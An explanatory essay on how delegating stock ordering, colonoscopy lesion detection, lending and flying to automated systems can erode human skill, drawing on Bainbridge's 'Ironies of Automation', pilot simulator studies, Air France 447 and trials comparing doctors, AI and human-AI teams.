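# Skill atrophy when supply chains, diagnosis and financial allocation are delegated to automated systems

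## What is handed over, and how skill can be lost

Skill atrophy, or deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It has become a practical question for shops, hospitals and lenders because their staff now leave automated systems to make many judgements they used to make themselves. Delegation means letting such a system make or carry out all or part of a decision that a person used to handle. How much skill people could lose depends on which part of a job the system takes over.

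A convenience store orders stock every day. The franchise owner, or an employee who knew the shop, used to set the quantities based on recent sales, the weather and a feel for the neighbourhood. At the Japanese chain Lawson, a system now forecasts demand and recommends order quantities in every store, according to Jiji Press' *TOKYO REPORT* (2025), and Seven-Eleven Japan has a similar tool. Seven-Eleven, which had 21,743 stores in February 2025, plans to extend its AI ordering to daily fresh goods with a longer shelf life. Its managers explained the plan in Google Cloud's *老舗コンビニエンス ストアの変革* (2025), a presentation on the chain's new computer system, pointing to ageing owners, a shrinking workforce and a workload that individual effort could no longer handle.

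In a colonoscopy, a doctor threads a camera through the large intestine and looks for growths that could become cancer. The people in the room used to do all the looking, but some doctors now use computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected lesions on a medical image or live video. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening* that GI Genius, the first AI device of this kind it authorised for colonoscopy, puts a green square over a suspicious spot and plays a short, quiet sound. The doctor still decides whether the square contains a lesion and what to do about it.

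Automation has gone further in lending. Loan officers used to read the application, payslips and credit record before deciding. Many lenders now use a scoring model to estimate the chance of default and settle straightforward cases without anyone reading them. Portfolio rebalancing has changed in a similar way. An adviser used to compare a client's holdings with the intended mix and place the trades, but an automated service can now do both whenever the mix drifts.

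### Degrees of delegation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can take over any of these stages, and the degree can differ from one stage to another. The paper uses a ten-step scale for the decision stage. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

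Detection software in colonoscopy mainly handles the analysis stage. It can mark only what the camera is pointing at, so the doctor, who steers the camera, still gathers the information, and also decides and acts. A store ordering system covers more of the stages, since it collects the sales figures, forecasts demand and proposes a quantity. The owner then accepts the proposal or overrides it, which means changing or rejecting what the system recommends. Automatic loan approval and rebalancing services can handle all four stages, at least for ordinary cases.

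The tasks handed over give a rough idea of where to look for lost skill. An endoscopist (a doctor who performs colonoscopies and similar examinations) who uses detection software still practises steering the instrument and removing growths, but gets less practice at searching the screen unprompted. A store owner who accepts every recommendation gets practice at accepting them but not at making the decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Checking a number and coming up with one are different skills, and someone can be good at only one of them.

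### Atrophy and its neighbours

The word "deskilling" came into the study of work through Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that managers break craft work into simple tasks and keep the planning for themselves, so that jobs require less skill and workers lose bargaining power. Deskilling in this sense happens to jobs, so a coppersmith whose trade disappears may still know how to work copper.

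Doctors who write about deskilling usually mean a change in the person, and they have added two newer, related terms. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as "loss of previously acquired skills", never-skilling as "failure to develop essential competencies" and mis-skilling as "reinforcement of incorrect behavior due to AI errors or bias". People often confuse these three with one another and with inattention, but each needs its own test.

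Reading electrocardiograms (heart traces) is a good example of a skill that can atrophy. Many of the machines that record them also print an interpretation, and a physician who learned to read the traces in training may have relied on the printout ever since. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) lists automated electrocardiogram reading among the areas where evidence of lost skill has already appeared. Detecting atrophy requires measuring unaided performance (how well a person does the task with the system switched off) both before and after the period of delegation. A comparison group who kept practising helps separate the effect of delegation from the effects of getting older, moving hospitals and seeing different patients.

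That before-and-after test fails for newcomers. The physician Samir Grover describes a trainee who performs nearly all of their early colonoscopies with the detection software running. Such a trainee has no earlier skill level to measure a decline from, so a researcher would have to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with the software and people who trained without it. A supervisor can sometimes detect never-skilling just by asking questions. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) relays the case of a second-year resident, a doctor still in specialist training, whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

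Mis-skilling leaves a person with a faulty skill. For example, a forecasting system might always order too little before a public holiday, and a new store manager might learn from it that this is the right amount. This could be tested by having the manager place the same orders without the system and checking whether the mistakes lean the same way as the system's. Someone who simply lacks skill should err in both directions. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that offers some support for this concern. Medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. This shows that bad explanations can mislead students, but to show mis-skilling, the same errors would have to appear later, without the explanations.

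Other people still have the skill but do not use it. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias is following its wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A loan officer who could easily spot an inflated income figure may approve the application because the system recommends it. If the officer catches the false figure when working alone but misses it with the recommendation in view, the problem is attention, and a refresher course in credit analysis will probably not help much. Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. We cannot tell from that figure alone whether the students did not know the medicine or did not look hard enough.

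Even with the right test, it can be hard to tell atrophy from a temporary change in habit. In one study, endoscopists found fewer growths without the software after a period of using it. Grover reports that some commentators suggested the endoscopists had started to search the screen differently because they expected the system to mark the growths. This could be real atrophy or a habit that a few weeks without the software would undo.

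### Why good results can hide a loss

A hospital mostly sees the combined results of its doctors and its software. Colonoscopy is usually judged by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In the trial behind the authorisation of GI Genius, the FDA compared a similar measure that also counted cancers. Doctors with the device found an adenoma or a cancer in 55.1% of patients, against 42.0% for doctors without it, in a main analysis of 263 people. That is a real benefit, but the comparison does not show how doctors who had used the device for some years would perform if it broke down.

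When a doctor works with software, their joint result can hide a large loss in the doctor's own skill. Suppose a doctor alone notices 80 of every 100 lesions, the software marks 90, their misses are unrelated, and the doctor follows up every correct mark. The software catches 18 of the doctor's 20 misses, so the pair find 98. If the doctor's skill drops until he or she notices only 60, the software catches 36 of the 40 misses, and the pair find 96. The doctor's misses have doubled, but the joint result has fallen by only two points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Real misses overlap more than this, since a lesion that is hard for a person to see may be hard for the software too, and doctors dismiss some correct marks. Even so, the more capable a system is, meaning the better its output when it works, the less its users' results depend on their own skill.

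If a system rarely stops working, people have few chances to discover by accident that they have lost a skill. Barbara Oakley (2026) makes this point in *Never-Skilling* about trainees, who can look competent as long as the AI is available. The only direct check is to switch the system off on purpose, but a hospital has a reason to leave it on if it believes the software finds more cancers.

### How quickly unused skills fade

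Psychologists have studied forgetting without practice for more than a century, often on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how one of them, Swift, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another investigator tested his typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies could not at first match their old performance, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. If this holds for modern professional work, retraining someone whose skill has atrophied should take less time than training someone who never had it.

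The best-known estimate of the loss comes from a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. It drew 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel reports that it found almost no loss within a day (0.01 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread) and a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after more than a year. On a bell curve, a drop that large would take an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the original group. But the long-interval figure is weakly supported, because only 2% of the data points, about four, went beyond one year. Roughly half covered a week or less.

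The loss of skill was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. It was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Arthur and colleagues had expected accuracy to fade more than speed, reasoning that learners get close to their best accuracy early in training and so have an illusion of mastery. Tatel doubts that the two scores are comparable, because people can be more accurate by slowing down.

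Results from workplace training are milder. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. None of its data went past 180 days, so it is weak evidence about someone who has delegated a task for five years.

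*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest review so far, covers 1,344 effects from 457 reports, including many with longer gaps. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half their gains from training after about 6.5 months, measured by accuracy, or about 13 months, measured by speed. But it covers only skills that involve movement, so it is much more relevant to handling an endoscope than to judging a borrower or a sales forecast. The older finding on cognitive tasks is probably a better guide to those judgments, and it suggests that skill fades faster.

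The studies give reason to be cautious about treating any of these figures as a forecast for experienced staff.

Most of the studies followed people who had recently learned a task and then stopped doing it. A loan officer with twenty years' experience has had far more practice, and if she still handles the difficult applications, she has not stopped. Tatel notes that individual studies do find less skill decay where people get occasional practice.

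### Where opinions divide

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Esko Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that firms have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from the technology, and that problems start when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to step in. Those workers are supposed to take over when the system fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle.

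The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skill its supervisors need to take over from it. Some people worry less, arguing that most of the lost skill is no longer needed because the system does the work better and rarely stops. Others think employers delegate too much because much of the harm falls on patients, borrowers and future employers. Still others fear that a whole society could lose the ability to take work back, even if each decision to delegate made sense at the time. The most hopeful view is that people can stay competent if their employers plan for it, for instance by having them practise regularly with the system off.

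## The view that automation destroys the skill needed to supervise it

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants, is still the starting point for people who worry about lost skill. It begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever a computer can do and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement defeats itself. Her argument rests on five premises, any of which could be false while the others are true.

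1. The system does the routine work, but a person still has to step in when there is trouble. Bainbridge expected this to last, because some parts of a process cost too much to automate and the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge.
2. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades as well, since people recall most easily what they use often.
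3. Watching does not supply the missing practice. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They are also poor watchers: Bainbridge cited research from 1950 on how even motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.
4. Whoever takes over starts without a picture of what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An alarm allows no such time.
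5. Trouble demands more than ordinary skill. Something has already gone wrong, so the usual actions may not work.

If all five hold, the supervisor of a more reliable system gets less practice for a harder job. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

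She put limits on the argument. Where a process is cheap and simple to stop, the system can shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic because no person can act in time. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice. The problem is worst when a system rarely fails, has to keep running, and leaves a person a few minutes to act. An airliner fits this description. A lender whose scoring model breaks down can usually stop approving loans for a day. However, its remaining loan officers may still struggle if for years they have seen only the applications that the model could not settle.

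### Testing pilots without the automation

Aviation has the longest record of people supervising machines that do their old job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

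The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. During the arrival they missed one of 48 assigned altitudes on autopilot and five of 48 when flying by hand with no computer guidance, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worst at holding their speed during abandoned landings, where they strayed in 12 of 32 cases when a guidance display showed them how to move the controls, but in only two of 32 without it. This does not look like atrophy, since 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised hand flying with the display on and only two said they practised with it off.

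The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, a method all 16 had learned in training but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But only one pilot made no errors. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted altitude, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

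The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert pilots to a faulty instrument, then introduced faults. Every pilot noticed when the altimeter began to lag, but only 11 checked it against another, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until they set off the warning for a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

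This difference between manual and cognitive skills matches the results of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. It also fits the broader finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Bainbridge's second premise therefore needs some adjustment. She expected physical control to deteriorate, especially its fine timing, but well-learned manual skills seem to last better than she thought.

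There is also some support for her point about watching. The experimenters asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without guidance. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, while the others lose them. That may be right, but distractible pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, regardless of how automation had affected their skills.

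A larger weakness of the study as evidence of atrophy is that it tested each pilot at only one point in their career, with no earlier score to compare and no group who had kept navigating by beacon. The pilots had once trained for the task but performed it poorly unaided, and lack of practice is the most likely explanation. But the usual kind of practice may not be enough to prevent this. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others, perhaps because such training repeats a few familiar failures.

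### Air France 447

The accident that people cite most often in this debate also began with a blocked airspeed system. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

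The false readings had lasted about a minute at most. The investigators' simulation indicated that if the co-pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in height.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The automation handed over control without warning, at high altitude and in turbulence, when the aircraft needed unusually careful handling. The captain's return closely matches her fourth premise. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he came back about a minute and a half into the emergency, and BEA judged that the problem was very difficult to diagnose for someone who had not seen the events unfold.

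The investigation did not establish that the co-pilots had lost a skill. Neither had ever trained at high altitude in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. This looks more like never-skilling than atrophy. BEA allowed for both, writing that training practices limited pilots' ability "to acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills". It also mentioned an internal Air France review that found some long-haul pilots' flying poor, but without earlier measurements nobody can tell whether those pilots had once flown better.

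BEA studied 13 earlier cases of the same fault, false airspeed readings, on similar Airbus aircraft. It found no sign that any crew had carried out the prescribed procedure, and four crews did not correctly identify the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flying limits. Crews therefore often had difficulty diagnosing the fault, but the fatal handling was unusual. However, all 13 crews survived to report what happened, so the sample could not include a crash.

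The aircraft's design made the diagnosis harder still. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. More practice at flying by hand would not have changed how the warning worked.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and held them solely responsible, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The verdict blames the companies rather than the crew, much as Bainbridge blamed designers for the position operators were in. But it concerns legal liability and adds nothing to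 what BEA reported about whether the co-pilots' skills had faded.

### From control rooms to AI

Bainbridge's argument has spread well beyond plants and cockpits. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay for software practitioners, applies it to office work in which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) do the job while a person watches and may intervene. People had the same role in the control rooms Bainbridge described in 1983. One of her warnings seems even more relevant here. She wrote that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. An agent that produces a hundred pages in a few minutes does not meet that condition, and neither does a credit model that weighs hundreds of variables.

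Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, extends the argument to systems that an organisation withdraws for good. A bank might drop a model because of a scandal or a new law, or because the supplier has stopped supporting it. By then the skilled staff may have gone, and those who remain may no longer trust their own decisions, a condition Frimpong calls "capability debris". Managers tend to assume that human judgement will return by itself. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, the staff may have weeks to prepare, but they then need the old skill every day. The paper is conceptual and offers no new measurements. One of its two main examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that no verified account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. A case from Finnish accounting offers more direct evidence of what happens when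 a firm switches such a system off.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to the safety profession. It argues that specialists treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, although their procedures and automation succeed only because people adapt when the plan does not fit. On this view, a hospital or warehouse that makes everyone follow the system's recommendation loses some of the improvisation that keeps the system working.

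The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) call the concern that relying on AI could make it harder to learn and keep skills "well grounded", citing the fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rates. They are less sure that it will erode basic cognitive abilities, which have proved hard to change. A radiologist might therefore get worse at reading scans without becoming a worse thinker. In a survey of US health-care workers described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, though these figures do not measure performance.

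### If skill is fading, why is flying safer?

Airline accidents became much rarer over the same decades in which computers took over most of the flying, so critics can reasonably question whether automation destroys the skill needed to supervise it.

Defenders of Bainbridge's view can reply that the accident rate can fall even while crews lose much of their skill, because it depends on both how often crews face a serious emergency and how often they mishandle one. Suppose that older aircraft had 100 emergencies in every million flights and crews mishandled 5% of them, causing five accidents. Newer aircraft have only ten emergencies, but crews mishandle 20% of them, causing two accidents. Accidents have fallen by more than half, although crews are four times as likely to mishandle an emergency. These numbers are invented, and the real accident rate also reflects better engines, weather forecasting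 and air traffic control.

Automation can also help during an emergency. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. She claimed that automation may add to the human operator's problems, which is a weaker claim than that it makes the whole system more dangerous. The safety record is strong evidence against the stronger claim but little evidence for or against hers.

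Airline crews also return to the simulator for refresher training, many airlines let them switch off the automation to practise, and rules cover manual flying practice. The record therefore comes from an industry that has followed part of Bainbridge's advice, and a lender or supermarket chain that automates without such practice cannot assume it will do as well. The record also includes many pilots who learned to fly by hand before they learned to supervise. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control may not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

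The safety record casts doubt on only the first of the five premises, that a person still has to step in. If rescues become rare enough, or a second machine can perform them, a company might accept that its staff are getting worse at them. Accident rates don't measure the other four: whether unused skills fade, whether watching maintains them, whether a person can take over without understanding the situation, and whether handling trouble takes unusual skill.

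## The view that most of the lost skill is no longer needed

Supporters of this view think people will seldom have to take over from automated systems. They accept that unused skills fade, but they see most of that fading as a sign of progress, because people usually stop practising a task once something else does it better. An employer who pays to preserve the old skill may therefore be wasting money, or even getting worse results.

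### Skills that people dropped without regret

The surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls an earlier version of this debate in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He used to worry that younger colleagues trained in robotic surgery and in laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and small cuts, would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. But the technology kept improving, and 15 to 20 years later surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

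This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out any patients who had complications before the technology improved. The claim is also about "many", not "all", so hospitals still need somebody who can operate the old way. Still, a worry about a lost skill can be reasonable at first and later stop applying.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, argues that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Telegraph operators had to be fluent in Morse code, a skill that lost its use when the telegraph lines disappeared. Navigation by the stars is a harder case. Sailors let it lapse once satellites could give them their position, but the Naval Academy later brought back basic training because it worried that someone might jam the satellite signals.

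The telegraph operator's task disappeared, but ships' crews still have to work out where they are. Diagnosis, stock ordering and lending are more like navigation, because the work still has to be done even as people do less of it. Appiah replies that a fleet needs only a few people who can use a sextant, the instrument for measuring the angle of a star above the horizon. The view that most people can safely lose a skill if some keep it is more modest and more plausible.

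### What practice costs

Staying in practice means sometimes doing the work without the system. If the system improves results, some people get worse service when it is off. In the GI Genius trial, the device helped doctors find an adenoma or a cancer in about 13 more patients per hundred. At that rate, a doctor who switched it off for one examination in ten would, over 1,000 examinations, find no adenoma or cancer in about 13 patients in whom the device would have helped to find one. Most adenomas never become cancer, but few patients would want to be among the 13. Practising on a simulator avoids this harm, though it still takes the doctor's time.

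Appiah makes a similar argument about endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after they had worked with AI. But a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients found that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. This is a relative increase, so on a detection rate of 40%, for example, it would be eight percentage points, not much more than the loss. However, a hospital that keeps the software on gets the gain at every examination and suffers the full loss only when the software is off. Appiah concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the help out of pride.

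### When adding a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

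The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. One team found both patterns using the same experimental set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in nearly all the pooled experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

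The comparison sets a high standard because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores. A hospital has to choose in advance, and it may choose wrongly even if it runs its own tests first.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 when eight unusual experiments were left out. The earlier pattern therefore held with generative AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. It would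 favour handing over whole sub-tasks rather than having a person check everything.

The best-known medical experiment of the earlier period is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half had only their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

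The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a tool that outscored them. Their scores with the tool could plausibly be anywhere from four points worse to eight points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The trial also did not test why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues warned against treating the result as a case for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 never had to question a patient or work out which details mattered.

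### What newer comparisons have found

In later trials, language models helped doctors more, but the models themselves also improved. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 41%, against 34% for those without it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same five cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which scored 86%.

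In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful form of teamwork with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either form of teamwork, so clinicians benefited from the AI but added nothing measurable to its performance alone.

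All of these trials used written cases, but Brodeur and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 real patients at a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, when staff knew least, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 52 patients, while two experienced doctors did so for 43 and 38. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 63 and the doctors at 60 and 54. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with similar figures, 67% for o1 and 55% for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model had only text. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers stressed that doctors also use images, sounds and other cues.

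Newer systems also do well when they have to gather the facts themselves. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish, in which the doctor or the AI had to ask the questions. Eight doctors named the right diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 82% for Doctorina, a commercial medical system. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, but four general-purpose models from other companies also beat the doctors, scoring between 67% and 79%. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 83% of complex cases in a simulation. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice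 as accurate as general physicians.

There is more dispute about whether doctors or AI systems choose treatments better. Doctors are still better at weighing the options, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026). In the Polish study, however, reviewers gave Doctorina's initial treatment plans an average of 84 out of 100 and the doctors' plans 61. Those scores are opinions about plans for simulated patients, so they do not settle who would treat real patients better over several months.

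People can also improve on AI drafts. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health-care professionals rated texts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of ratings for AI drafts revised by doctors were four or higher, compared with 65% for texts by doctors alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which combining people and AI did more for writing and other creative tasks than for decisions.

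### Knowing when to overrule

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight and found little evidence that it works. This matters to anyone who accepts the arguments above but still wants a person in place to stop the worst mistakes. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they reject some correct recommendations and follow some wrong ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

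Some of this evidence is open to argument. A judge may detain someone for a reason the algorithm was never meant to consider, so an override is not always a mistake. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green still favors checks on algorithms, and proposes requiring a government agency to justify using one, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before starting.

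Bainbridge's supporters can cite the same findings. People who were good at identifying birds improved on the AI's answers, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews made them worse. If years of delegation turn a skilled checker into a poor one, the checker's overrides will start to do harm, and removing the checker will look sensible even though the delegation caused the problem.

This reply is weaker where the machine beats people who are still in practice. The Boston doctors were experienced, and nothing in the study suggests they did worse than o1 because they had lost skill by relying on AI. On that evidence, keeping doctors like them fully practised would not bring them up to the machine's level at that task. It might still help them recognise when the machine is wrong, which an average score does not measure.

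### Why a calculator is an easier case

Losing a skill to a system is harmless under three conditions:

1. The system is nearly always available.
2. Its errors are rare, or something other than the lost skill can catch them.
3. People can judge its output without the lost skill.

A pocket calculator meets all three conditions. It is cheap enough to keep a spare, and it gives the same answer to the same sum every time. The most likely error is a mistyped number, which the user can usually catch by making a rough estimate or repeating the calculation. A shopkeeper has to know that the bill is price times quantity, but she does not need to know how to do long multiplication. Liu (2026), in *Skill Rot and Skill Augmentation*, describes this as a shift from computing to interpreting.

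It is less clear that a diagnostic system meets them. A hospital can arrange backup systems, but staff already depend on the technology. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon of Duke Health says in Tanner's article. Diagnostic systems also make errors far more often than calculators do. Doctorina's first choice of diagnosis was wrong in 27 of the 150 simulated consultations, although the doctors were wrong more often. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models and found them weakest at listing the conditions a patient might have.

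Other AI systems could catch some of these errors. In 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, at least one of the four general-purpose models was right. In the other eight, all five systems were wrong, and in seven of those the doctors who saw the case were wrong too. This is some of the best evidence for the view, since it suggests that unaided doctors would rarely get a case right when several systems had got it wrong. But only one or two doctors saw each case, and when the systems disagree, a person or another system still has to decide which is right.

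The third condition is the most disputed. A wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as a correct one to anyone who does not know the medicine. Supporters can answer that nobody has to judge each diagnosis, because a hospital can judge the system by its record, just as patients take drugs whose chemistry they do not understand. However, somebody has to compile the record, and in the studies by Goh and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues and Nkansah and colleagues, doctors graded the machines' answers. A health service could need fewer doctors with this skill, much as a navy needs only a few people who can use a sextant, but it would still need some.

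Stock ordering meets some of the conditions more easily. A shop owner who cannot forecast demand can still see empty shelves or spoiled food within days. But if the system never orders a product that customers would have bought, the sales figures will not show the loss. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. Skilled people might notice such gaps, but when planners override forecasts, they can make them less accurate as well as more accurate.

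### Where the freed time goes

Supporters of this view also argue that people who give up one skill gain time to learn another. Appiah cites Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who studied American pulp mills in the 1980s as computers took over the controls. Operators who had once judged pulp by touch began spending more time anticipating problems, and one told her that "just thinking" had become part of the job. After spreadsheets arrived, accountants no longer had to add up columns and could spend more time on tax strategy and risk. A 2024 study of programmers using an AI assistant found that they spent less time writing code and more time checking it.

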